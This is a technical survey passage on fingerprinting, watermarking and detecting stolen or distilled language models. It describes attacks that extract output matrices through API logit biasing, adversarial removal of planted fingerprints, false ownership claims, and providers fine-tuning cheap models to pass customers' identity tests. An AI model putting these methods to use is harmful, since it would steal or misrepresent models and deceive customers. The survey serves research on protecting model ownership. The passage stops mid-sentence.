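A thief cannot move this subspace by changing the coordinates of the hidden vector. Replacing *h* with *Th* and *W* with *WT*⁻¹ gives (*WT*⁻¹)(*Th*) = *Wh*, and the columns of *WT*⁻¹ span the same subspace as those of *W*. Adding one vector to every row of *W* moves the subspace but leaves the probabilities unchanged. An investigator can cancel that change by subtracting the average from each list of logits. In the example, changing the column to (3, 2, −2) and subtracting its average of 1 restores (2, 1, −3). The same step works on the logarithms of the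 probabilities, because they differ from the logits only by a constant.

Two groups used this property in March 2024 to learn about closed models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected the logits for many random prompts and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. With more than *d* prompts, only *d* singular values are clearly above zero, so counting them gives *d*. For Pythia-1.4B, whose *d* is 2,048, they counted 2,047. They also recovered the whole output matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20.

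Carlini and colleagues recovered these matrices only up to a change of coordinates. Their attack gives *WG* for some unknown *d* × *d* matrix *G*. They prove that no set of queries could determine *W* exactly in a transformer with residual connections, because the residual stream can be written in different coordinates without changing the model's outputs. Models can still be compared, because the columns of *WG* and *W* span the same subspace.

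Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had a *d* of about 4,096. They also proposed using the subspace as a signature. In tests on saved versions of open models, they could tell from a single full output which version produced it. In the 100,000-token example, a random direction would have about 4% of its squared length inside the subspace, so an output from the wrong model is easy to spot.

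The signature's precision limits its use for finding derived models. Fine-tuning that changes *W* also tilts the subspace, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity to detect unannounced updates to a service. If the developer of a derived model trained only the other layers, the model's subspace would exactly match the source's, which would be very strong evidence. If the developer changed *W*, the investigator would have to measure the distance between the suspect's outputs and the source's subspace, then compare it with the distances for unrelated models. A distilled student with fresh weights has its own output matrix, so it will usually have its own subspace unless it reproduces the teacher's logits almost perfectly.

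### What services still reveal

No major service returned all the logits even in 2024. Some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users add a bias β to the logits of chosen tokens. Together these options were enough. Biasing token *i* brings it into the list of likely tokens, next to an unbiased token *r* that the service would have listed anyway. If *p*′ stands for the biased probabilities, then

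log(*pᵢ*/*pᵣ*) = log(*p*′ᵢ/*p*′ᵣ) − β

Repeating this for every token gives the full output. With five probabilities per reply and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 25,000 queries. Once the investigator knows the subspace, *d* of the values determine all the others, so each further output takes only about 800 queries.

Carlini and colleagues informed the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. Hu and colleagues describe OpenAI's service as returning the 20 most likely tokens. That is far too few for the subspace test unless the tester has some way to bring in other tokens. Any 20 numbers will normally fit somewhere in a 4,096-dimensional subspace, so the test needs more than 4,096 token values for the same prompt. Tests that compare preferences need far fewer values. With only the top 20 probabilities for models derived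 from Llama 3 8B, LLMPrint detected as many fine-tuned models as before, and 83% of quantised ones instead of 88%.

### Memory of the training order

None of these tests has a provable false-positive rate. Kuditipudi and colleagues obtain one by using the order in which the source's developer presented the training examples. Language models memorise recent examples slightly better than early ones, so a model derived from the source should predict the source's later examples a little better than its early ones. They compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

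Suppose the source's developer trained on example *x*ᵢ at step *t*ᵢ. The test calculates the log-likelihood that the suspect μ gives to each of *n* examples, and then the Spearman correlation between these values and the steps:

ρ(log μ(*x*ᵢ), *t*ᵢ)

Some texts are much easier to predict than others, which adds noise. The researchers therefore usually replace log μ(*x*ᵢ) with log(μ(*x*ᵢ)/μ₀(*x*ᵢ)), where μ₀ is a reference model that had no access to the source's training order.

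The guarantee works like the one for hidden units. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, every order was equally likely. A suspect model that is independent of the training run can match the real order better than other orders only by chance, so its p-value is uniformly distributed. This holds even if the suspect was trained on the same documents, as long as its developer shuffled them separately. A poor reference model makes the test less likely to detect a derived model but does not raise the false positive rate.

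When Kuditipudi's group tested models on their own training data, the correlations were typically only 0.001 to 0.1. A large sample makes up for such small values, because ρ·√*n* is roughly standard normal when the models are independent. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.38 over 1,000 examples and about 10⁻²³ over a million.

The group tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The paper's abstract reports p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, but its tables contain seven exceptions. Four of the seven still had p-values below 10⁻⁴. The other three, at 0.027 or higher, were Pythia models of 1.4 billion weights that had become much worse at predicting their original training data, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for their sources. The group notes that these three models escaped detection but were of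 much lower quality than their sources. However, a model specialised in finance, for example, could predict general web text badly and still be good enough for its purpose.

This test gave the right result for the two Pythia runs on which the comparison of next tokens had been misleading. Pythia-1.4B had a p-value of 0.15 against the training order of the deduplicated run, while the fine-tuned version that had looked less similar had a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹ against the order of its true source. The test also revealed a probable labelling error. The published model Pythia-2.8B-deduped showed no trace of the order in which it was supposedly trained on the deduplicated data (p = 0.91), but a clear trace of the other order (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

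Long further training weakens the trace but doesn't necessarily erase it. The order of OLMo 7B's first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later OLMo version trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, reaching a p-value below 10⁻⁴ took 256 million tokens of queries.

### The training-order test without probabilities

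If a service returns only text, the investigator can give it the beginning of a training example and check whether the next token it returns matches the real one. One reply gives a crude estimate of the real token's probability, but the test needs only a rough ranking of the examples. With 3 million examples and one reply per example, Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B. With four replies per example, the p-value fell to 6 × 10⁻⁷. They estimated that a typical test with 8 million short sequences would have cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

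Sometimes the investigator cannot query the suspect model and has only published text, such as posts from a social media account. One version of the test counts how many short phrases in this text also occur in each batch of the source model's training data, and checks whether later batches have more matches. This requires a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million.

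Another version repeats the last part of the source's training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the original model assigns the suspect text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. In very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. That experiment used only two retrained models for comparison, and these p-values are approximate. In the small models, the method also lost its statistical power once the suspect's developer had fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the source was trained on.

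Every version of the test needs the source model's training data and a record of their order, which few developers publish. The owner can run the test privately, but others then have to trust the result. Kuditipudi's group suggests disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The owner would also have to show that the record is older than the dispute. Otherwise a dishonest owner could query the suspect model first, sort the examples by the likelihoods it gave them, and present the result as the training order.

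### What counts as dependence

A low p-value in this test shows a connection with the source's training run, but the models may not share weights. For example, the Pythia models of different sizes have separate weights, but EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order. The models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights all had p-values below 10⁻²² when tested against that order. The test could therefore flag a developer who trained a new model on a published dataset in its published order, even if they didn't use anyone else's weights.

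A distilled student is also dependent in this sense. The test of Zhu and colleagues counts a student with fresh weights as independent, because reordering the teacher's hidden units would not have changed the teacher's outputs. But reordering the teacher's training data would have slightly changed its probabilities, and the student would have been trained on different text. The null hypothesis of Kuditipudi's test is therefore false for the student, and a low p-value would not be a false positive.

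The paper does not try the test on a student, so it is unclear whether the test could detect one in practice. The phrase-counting experiment shows that generated text contains some trace of the training order, which a student could in principle pick up. But the trace was faint even in 19 million tokens written by the source, and a student would learn it only indirectly. A high p-value would therefore be weak evidence that a suspected model is not a student. Even if the p-value were low, it would not show whether the developer had copied the source's weights or trained on its replies.

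## Marks planted by the owner: trigger fingerprints and weight watermarks

An owner who plants a mark in a model before releasing it can make the chance that an unrelated model has the same mark as small as they want. Intrinsic fingerprints don't give the owner this control. However, a mark added after the theft won't be in the thief's copy.

A student trained from fresh weights will normally have neither a weight watermark nor a trigger fingerprint, because it does not reuse the owner's weights and its training text does not contain the secret prompts. Only an output watermark is likely to pass to students.

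### Training in a trigger and checking it

The owner writes a list of secret prompts, picks a reply for each, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. Mixing in ordinary text keeps the model's other answers mostly unchanged. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the prompts and counts the matching replies.

Suppose there are ten prompts, and an unrelated model gives each planted reply by chance once in 1,000 times. If the matches are independent, the probability of two or more is

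1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 · 0.001 · 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. Requiring three matches lowers it to about 1 in 8 million. A stolen copy that still gives each reply 90% of the time would almost certainly produce at least two matches. Even if later training had reduced that rate to 30%, it would do so 85% of the time.

### Binding prompts to replies

A dishonest accuser could ask someone else's model ten odd questions, write down the answers and claim to have planted them. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, try to prevent this with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. Trial and error is the fastest known way to find a text that gives a chosen number.

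In Chain & Hash, the owner writes a list of questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner hashes the question together with both complete lists. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the reply. Changing one question therefore changes the reply assigned to every question.

Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing all ten replies is 1/256¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴, but their check requires only two matches out of ten. An accuser could pick ten questions that the suspect already answers with a reply on the list, then try different versions of the lists until the hash assigns matching replies to two of them. Each question matches with probability 1/256, so about one version in 1,500 would pass, and a computer could find one almost instantly. Requiring more matches makes this search much harder,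 and proof that the lists existed before the suspect model was built rules it out.

The mark also has to survive normal use. If a service's system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, every reply may begin differently. The researchers trained each question with many system prompts and with random tokens around it. Without the varied system prompts, the pirate instruction made the check fail on all three models tested. With them, questions made of random tokens drew the planted reply with over 99% probability under all seven system prompts tested, while natural questions averaged 83%.

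They also fine-tuned a marked Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In most settings, the owner then needed between one and six trials for a 99% chance of two correct replies, but one setting required 270. When another model reworded the suspect's replies, two of the ten fingerprints survived, the minimum for a match.

### Sensible but uncommon replies

Teaching a model an arbitrary reply to a natural question tends to damage its other answers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) instead choose replies the model might plausibly have given anyway. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, and picks at random from the next three. If the six most likely tokens have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 12%, 6%, 4% and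 3%, the method skips the first three and picks one of the others. The chosen tokens had an average probability of 1.4% before training.

The random choice limits false positives for any unrelated suspect. Such a model has no information about which of the three tokens the owner picked, so it matches each one with probability at most 1/3. For *M* prompts, the probability of more than *m* matches, where *m* is above *M*/3, is at most

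exp(−(2/*M*)·(*m* − *M*/3)²)

With 100 prompts and *m* = 60, the bound is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. It requires only that the owner chose at random and kept the choices secret, whereas the rate of 1 in 1,000 used for Chain & Hash came from measurements on unmarked models.

Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 Perinucleus fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss on standard benchmarks. When the fingerprints instead paired natural questions with random replies, performance dropped significantly after 256. Over 60% of the fingerprints in a model with 8,192 Perinucleus fingerprints survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. In a comparison using 1,024 fingerprints, 77% of the Perinucleus ones survived, compared with 9% of those with random replies.

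An owner needs many fingerprints because each check reveals the prompts to the suspect's operator, who can then block them. Having many also helps an owner who gives each customer a differently marked copy. Three dishonest customers could compare their copies' replies and refuse to answer whenever they differ. In one experiment, researchers added each of 2,048 fingerprints to each copy with a probability of 24.3%, so a copy had about 500. Any three copies then share about 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29 fingerprints, and the customers would still answer those prompts because their copies agree. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven of those 29. With this many fingerprints, the owner could almost always identify at least one of the three.

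### Memorised texts

Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, plant no unusual replies at all. The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles, and later checks whether the suspect has memorised them. A model gives a memorised text a much higher probability than slightly altered versions of it. For each text *x*, the owner replaces 30% of the tokens in several different ways and calculates

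*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x*′)

where the *x*′ are the altered versions. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which would give memorised texts the lower scores.) Changing words makes some texts much less probable in any model. The owner therefore subtracts the same quantity for a reference model, fine-tuned on similar texts but not on these 100.

The test flags a text if its result exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets so that the test flags at most 5% of comparable texts not used for the mark. For an unrelated model, the test should therefore flag about 5 of the 100 texts used for the mark. If the owner picked those 100 at random from a larger collection, this holds even if the suspect model's developer trained it on the whole collection.

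The table shows how many marks Xu and colleagues could still detect in Llama 2 7B after various changes. The last three rows use different rules for choosing which weights to prune.

| Change to the marked model | EverTracer, news articles | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 79% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a set of chats | 76% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of instructions | 78% | 0% |
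| Pruning 20%, least important weights | 72% | 70% |
| Pruning 20%, random weights | 27% | 30% |
| Pruning 5%, smallest weights by sum of absolute values | 13% | 30% |

The low percentages after pruning can still be useful evidence. An unrelated model would have 13 or more of 100 texts flagged only about 0.15% of the time, if the texts are independent. For Chain & Hash, 30% means three matches out of ten, which is above its threshold of two.

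The zeros are harder to explain, because Russinovich and colleagues found that Chain & Hash usually survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. They trained the mark with several prompt formats and let the owner adapt the format to the fine-tuned model. If the other group's version lacked these steps, that might explain the difference. Until someone tests both versions under the same conditions, an owner can't count on Chain & Hash surviving fine-tuning.

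Merging is another common way to lose a mark. EverTracer's mark was still detectable when the marked model contributed only 10% of the merged weights, whereas Chain & Hash's had largely disappeared even when the marked model contributed 70%. The method in *KinGuard* (2026) plants a body of knowledge instead of fixed replies, and its mark also survived merging almost completely. EverTracer requires token probabilities, so an owner cannot use it on a service that returns only text.

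### An identifier in the order of the units

Traditional weight watermarks require extra training, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this training by storing an identifier in the order of the hidden units and attention heads, since that order does not affect the model's function.

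For example, three units can store one bit. Only two orders, (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), move every unit from its original place, so one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. The method avoids orders that leave a unit in place, because someone with several copies could use those units to work out part of the original order.

Llama 2 7B has 65 orders that can carry the identifier. Each of its 32 blocks has one for the feed-forward units and one for the heads, and the residual stream has one more. An error-correcting code spreads the identifier over all 65. The code works best when the owner can tell which orders someone has changed. Changed orders are easy to spot because very few orders are valid. Of the 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders of a block's heads, only 2²⁴, or about 17 million, encode a value. If the owner can recognise all the damaged orders, a single intact one is enough to recover the identifier.

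To read the mark, the owner matches the suspect model's units to those of the original, unmarked model. This takes about 34 seconds for Llama 2 7B. Luan and colleagues tested six models after quantisation to as little as 2 bits, pruning of up to 70% of the weights, and fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens. In 78 tests they found one damaged order, which the code could correct.

Partial reordering does not remove the mark either. In two million trials on Llama 3.2 1B, the identifier was still recoverable every time after 32 of the model's 33 orders were scrambled. Scrambling all 33 erased the identifier but never produced a different valid one. A thief who knows the method can therefore erase the mark in seconds without harming the model.

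Erasing the mark hides which customer's copy leaked, but not that the model is a copy, because the owner can still match the scrambled units to the original's and find nearly identical weights. The owner also needs this matching to read an intact mark. Luan and colleagues show that the matching withstands rescaling and changes to the query and key matrices. They did not test it against a general rotation of the residual stream or changes of coordinates between the value and output matrices, which the owner would have to undo before matching the units.

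Giving each customer a copy with its units in a random order would also strengthen the exact test of Zhu and colleagues, because every order would then be equally likely by design. The owner could identify which copy leaked by running the test against each customer's order, unless the thief had scrambled the units.

### Deliberate removal

Ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test because the person doing it isn't trying to remove the mark. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a hostile service operator who has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts. Most of the schemes plant a mark, while a few search for prompts that already get an unusual reply from the unmodified model. Three of the researchers had also worked on Perinucleus.

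The success rate in the table is the share of fingerprint prompts on which the owner's check failed. Some schemes appear in several rows because they have more than one weakness.

| Weakness | Schemes affected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The check requires the exact planted reply | 7 | 94–100% |
| The model is unusually confident in the planted reply | 5 | 100% |
| The prompts do not look like ordinary queries | 4 | 100% |
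| The planted behaviour leaves statistical traces in other replies | 3 | 65–100% |

The attacks had a 100% success rate against both Chain & Hash and Perinucleus, and they usually lowered the model's benchmark performance by less than 10%. The most resistant scheme trains the model to put a statistical watermark in its replies on one subject, such as health, and the attacks' success rate against it was 65%.

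An attack that suppresses the planted reply on most prompts can still leave enough matches to identify a stolen model. In one experiment with 128 Chain & Hash fingerprints, the owner counted a match if the planted reply appeared anywhere in the response, and the attack succeeded on 95% of prompts, leaving about six matches. If chance matches occurred once in 1,000 prompts, the probability of six or more out of 128 would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But a word like "Sure" is much more likely to appear somewhere in a response than at the start, so the owner would first have to measure the rate of chance matches on unrelated models.

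Nasery and colleagues recommend natural prompts, planted replies that do not stand out in the model's probabilities, checks that do not depend on exact wording, and fingerprints that reveal nothing about one another. EverTracer follows some of this advice, but Nasery and colleagues did not attack it because they considered only tests that work without token probabilities.

Legal disputes create another opportunity to remove a fingerprint, because the owner may have to show the accused developer at least one prompt and its reply to prove ownership. The developer could pass these to others, who could then train their copies to respond differently. *iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, addresses this with a secret key from a registration authority. The key sets up a separate encoder that scrambles prompts, and the owner trains the model to recover the original text from them. A judge later sends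 the test prompts and accepts replies that are similar enough to the expected text.

This method passed every check on 12 models under more than ten kinds of attack. However, the scrambled prompts look nothing like ordinary queries, so an operator might recognise and refuse them.

### False owners

Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a model can look for an intrinsic fingerprint in it, so finding one does not show who made the model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) shows that a dishonest accuser can also construct test inputs that make many independent models react in the same way, and use them to claim those models falsely. These attacks succeeded against every scheme that fitted the paper's general description, and also worked on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

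Rival claims can also arise when more than one company marks a model. Suppose company P publishes a marked model, company A fine-tunes it and adds its own mark, and company B fine-tunes A's version. B's model may contain both marks. Russinovich and colleagues would settle the dispute by checking the earlier versions, because A's model contains P's mark but P's model doesn't contain A's. The preprint version of *iSeal* (2025) also concludes that a company that fine-tunes a marked model can claim only its own variant.

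### Services that imitate another model

A service can also fake a fingerprint to convince customers they are getting a better model. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang and colleagues studied a provider that advertises a strong model but runs a cheaper one, fine-tuned to pass customers' tests. The provider knows what kind of questions the tests use, but not the exact questions.

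The analysis concerns a single weight matrix. Let *W* be the strong model's matrix, *W*′ the weak model's, and *R* = *W* − *W*′. Low-rank fine-tuning adds a matrix of rank *r*, which can correct the weak model in at most *r* directions. If *R* has a higher rank, no such correction can remove the difference on every input. But the provider only has to match the strong model on the test questions. If the vectors for those questions span only ten directions, a correction of rank ten can remove the difference on all of them. A customer with a small set of similar questions is therefore easy to fool, especially with a weak classifier, which may miss the differences that remain.

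Zhang's group found that fine-tuned weak models could consistently pass several existing tests of a model's general behaviour while remaining useful for ordinary queries. A secret trigger would be much harder to imitate, since a provider that has never seen the replies could not train a weak model to give them. But customers normally don't know the owner's triggers, and publishing them would let any provider copy them.

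### Commitment in advance

An owner can keep a mark secret until a dispute and still prove that it existed beforehand. Before releasing the model, the owner combines the prompts and replies with a long random string, hashes the result and publishes the hash with a date. During a dispute, the owner reveals the prompts, replies and random string, and anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches the published hash. If the owner hashes each prompt and its reply separately, they can reveal one fingerprint at a time and keep the rest for future disputes.

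This stops an accuser from choosing questions after seeing the suspect's answers, which closes the gap in Chain & Hash. However, *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a false owner can still prepare inputs that work on many models and register them before the victim's model exists. With language models, the prompt could ask for the planted reply, and any model that follows instructions would then match. *FIT-Print* proposes test inputs aimed at a specific target output as a remedy. A judge can also send the registered prompts to models known to be unrelated and reject the claim if they match too.

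## Detecting a model trained on another model's outputs

Distillation is harder to detect than other kinds of copying. The exact weight tests don't detect a student trained from fresh weights, and the student normally doesn't respond to the owner's secret triggers. It can inherit the teacher's writing style, but so can a model whose developer never queried the teacher. People post chatbot replies on websites and in public datasets, so a developer who trains on web text will collect some of them.

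A useful test must distinguish deliberate distillation from incidental exposure to teacher text in web data. Testing a model cannot reveal its developer's intentions, but the amount of teacher text in its training data is a clue, because such text usually makes up most of the data in a distillation run and only a small part of a web collection. The test must also distinguish one teacher from another, which is difficult when the candidates have learned from each other. If model B learned from model A, a student of B may also resemble A.

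AI companies mostly look for distillation in records of who queried their services, as Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. Several groups have tried to detect it by examining the student model itself.

### Comparing a suspect with its earlier version

An obvious test is to check how probable the suspect model finds each candidate teacher's text. As in the training-order test, some texts are easier to predict than others, so Rawat and colleagues compare the suspect with a reference model, usually an earlier version of it from before the suspected distillation. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's reply *y*, the score is

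*f* = ℓ_R(*x*, *y*) − ℓ_S(*x*, *y*)

where ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the average losses per token of the reference and the suspect. A high score means that the suspect predicts this teacher much better than its earlier version did. The test picks the teacher with the highest scores over about 200 prompts.

Suppose the reference model has a loss of 0.6 on teacher A's replies and 1.2 on teacher B's, while the suspect model has losses of 0.5 and 0.8. The suspect's loss is lower on A's replies than on B's. But each teacher's score is the reference's loss minus the suspect's, which gives 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, so B is the more likely teacher.

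Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 students themselves, training each on about 1,000 replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. With four candidate teachers, and maths problems that the students had not trained on, the test identified the right teacher for all 19. Raw probability identified the right teacher for only two. Scoring the student's text under each teacher, the idea behind Huang and colleagues' distillation test, did so for nine.

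The test also picked the right teacher for seven public models trained on text from DeepSeek's R1, this time from ten candidates. But it failed on all seven when it used only R1's final answers, without the reasoning before them. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so outsiders often could not run this test on a closed teacher, although its owner could. The test also requires the suspect's token probabilities.

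Unusual instructions can make the teacher harder to identify. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote its replies under a highly customised prompt, the test identified it for only two of four students. Giving the candidate teachers a few of the student's replies as examples raised this to three. The test's accuracy also depends on the reference model. For an instruction-tuned Llama student of GPT-OSS-120B, the test always chose the wrong teacher if the reference model had no instruction tuning.

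Picking the most likely teacher assumes that the true teacher is among the candidates. To avoid this assumption, Rawat and colleagues name a teacher only if its average score beats the runner-up's by more than a threshold, which they set using students whose teachers are known. With this rule, they detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, they never named a wrong one as long as the students used to set the threshold included others of the same teacher. Without such students, they named a wrong teacher in five of 19 cases. An investigator who doesn't know the teacher could easily lack such students.

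The paper's p-values do not remove this risk. With four candidates, a teacher that scores highest on all 200 prompts gets a p-value of (1/4)²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. But the null hypothesis is only that the ranking on each prompt is random, which an undistilled model could easily violate by consistently favouring one candidate's style.

The test is also so sensitive that a teacher's first-place ranking is weak evidence of how much of its text the developer used. In one experiment, the right teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 of its replies.

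Rawat and colleagues also applied the test to models of unknown origin. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had moved most towards R1 since its November 2024 preview. The dates fit, because R1 came out in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. For GPT-OSS, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but the only older OpenAI model available was GPT-2 XL, which is far too different to be a reliable reference. If R1 did learn from o1, GPT-OSS might resemble R1 because OpenAI made both o1 and GPT-OSS. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary.

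### Testing without an earlier version

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, replace the earlier version with shadow models, which an investigator trains for comparison. They trained 50 distilled shadows on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning and 50 independent shadows on reference answers to the same questions. For each question *i*, they measured how well a model predicts the teacher's reasoning, *g*ᵢ, and compared the suspect's value with those of the two groups:

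λᵢ = log(*p*(*g*ᵢ | distilled) / *p*(*g*ᵢ | independent))

The suspect's total score is the sum of λᵢ over 500 questions. A single question is weak evidence, with an AUC of 0.67, but the evidence accumulates. If each question multiplied the odds of distillation by 1.05 and the questions were independent, all 500 together would multiply the odds by about 40 billion.

The test computes the p-value by ranking the suspect among the independent shadows, so with 50 shadows the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and suspects built on Llama 3.2 3B, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one at a significance level of 0.02. It worked equally well when it used only the suspect's most likely next token instead of its probabilities.

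Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training lowered the scores, especially when a different model did the rewriting. The test still flagged every suspect, though it used only 20 shadows per group and a significance level of 0.05. Retraining the distilled shadows on paraphrased text restored a clear gap.

The test conditions were favourable because the suspects had the same base model and training procedure as the shadows, and the test questions came from the suspects' own training data. A real owner would have to find such questions in its query logs. Training 100 shadows of a large model would also be very expensive. Chen and Du report no test on students of a different teacher, so their result does not show that the method can tell teachers apart.

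*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither shadow models nor training data, but tests it only on image models. For image classifiers, the method uses the student's weights to generate artificial pictures that the student classifies with confidence, then picks the candidate teacher whose answers on those pictures are closest to the student's. With 100 pictures, it identified the right teacher among four candidates for 87% of students trained on CIFAR-10, and among three candidates for 75% of those trained on ImageNet. For ten text-to-image models, it compared the pictures that student and teacher produced from an empty prompt, and identified every teacher.

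How well the method works depends on how strongly the teacher influenced the student. In one experiment, the students learned partly from true labels and partly from a teacher's outputs. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight, a student could be as close to an independent model with the same design as the student as it was to its teacher, and the method failed.

### Watermarks that pass to students

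An owner who watermarks a teacher's text can test for the watermark instead of judging whether a resemblance is unusual. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the model adds a fixed amount to the logits of the green tokens. Unmarked text is about half green, so the probability that at least 120 of 200 tokens are green by chance is about 0.003.

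Raising logits changes the model's token probabilities. Other watermarking schemes, including Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, leave those probabilities alone and draw the next token using numbers generated from the key instead of ordinary random numbers. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is as likely as it would be without the watermark.

Such watermarks are now in wide use. The EU has required AI companies to mark generated content since 2 August 2026, and Anthropic marks text from Claude models released since then. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* reports that the method builds on SynthID-Text and covers texts of more than 200 tokens. Anthropic says that the mark has no practical effect on quality and cannot be traced to a user. In Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response*, Alexander Cui of GPTZero,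 which sells AI-text detectors, says that the mark slightly lowers quality and that rewriting the text with another model generally removes it.

AI companies tightly control their watermark detectors and keys, so most people cannot check for a watermark, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anyone looking for Claude's watermark in a suspected student model would need Anthropic's help. Finding it would not show which account had supplied the training text, because the watermark does not identify users.

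In 2024, Tom Sander and others showed that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark. They called such text radioactive. For example, if the watermark's key often makes the teacher write "large" instead of "big" after certain words, the student learns that habit. When only the student's text is available, their detector counts the tokens that the key favours, but only after word sequences that also occur in the teacher's watermarked text.

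This count becomes weak when the watermark depends on several preceding tokens, because long sequences rarely recur. It also weakens when the teacher generates text at a low temperature, which makes it choose its most likely token more often and leaves the key fewer choices to influence.

### Choosing tokens for their effect on a student

An ordinary green list raises all green tokens equally, including ones that a student is unlikely to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead choose tokens by their expected effect on a student. The owner cannot know which model a thief will train, so a small proxy model stands in for it. If the proxy gives token *t* the probability *q*ₜ, and the green tokens have a total probability of *L*, the change to the teacher's logit is proportional to

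Δₜ = *q*ₜ(1 − *L*) for a green token, and Δₜ = −*q*ₜ*L* for a red one.

Suppose the proxy gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and two red tokens 0.3 and 0.1. Then *L*, the total green probability, is 0.6, and the changes are 0.20 and 0.04 for the green tokens and −0.18 and −0.06 for the red ones. The method therefore acts mostly on tokens that were already likely, which keeps the text more natural. The formula approximates how much training on each token would raise the proxy's overall tendency to produce green tokens.

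To test a suspect, the owner measures the share *g* of green tokens that it produces after *n* different contexts. If the suspect is independent of the key and half the vocabulary is green, the p-value is at most

exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²)

With a green share of 52%, this bound is 0.45 for 1,000 contexts and 0.0003 for 10,000.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary green list on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the hardest case, the student was a Llama model, the proxy was a Qwen model, and the test used only the student's text. The method detected 55 of 100 students and flagged none of 100 unmarked ones, while the green list detected 24%. With only 100 unmarked students tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3% (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three).

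The teacher solved far fewer problems as the mark got stronger, from about 80% with a weak mark to 67% at the strength used in this comparison and 52% with a stronger mark. Few customers would accept such a loss, and Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the replies to suspicious requests. The thief may then end up with a mixture of marked and unmarked text. In their experiments, the signal weakened as the share of marked text fell, and neither method gave strong evidence at low shares. They did not test paraphrased text.

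*How To Catch a Distilled Model* reports a small experiment that trains a mark into the teacher's weights. The teacher learns to make certain tokens slightly more or less likely whenever one of 32 chosen hidden units is active. The mark was clear in a student trained on the teacher's probabilities. In a student trained on the teacher's text alone, the p-values were 0.012 and 0.035, which did not meet the experiment's threshold.

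### Finding the watermark's direction

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for a watermark without counting tokens. They compared students trained on marked and unmarked replies to the same problems. Both groups' weights moved in a common direction as they learned the task, but the marked text added a small movement in another direction that depended on the key. An investigator with only the suspect's text cannot see its weights, so the detector, WM-Basin, estimates this direction with a separate probe model:

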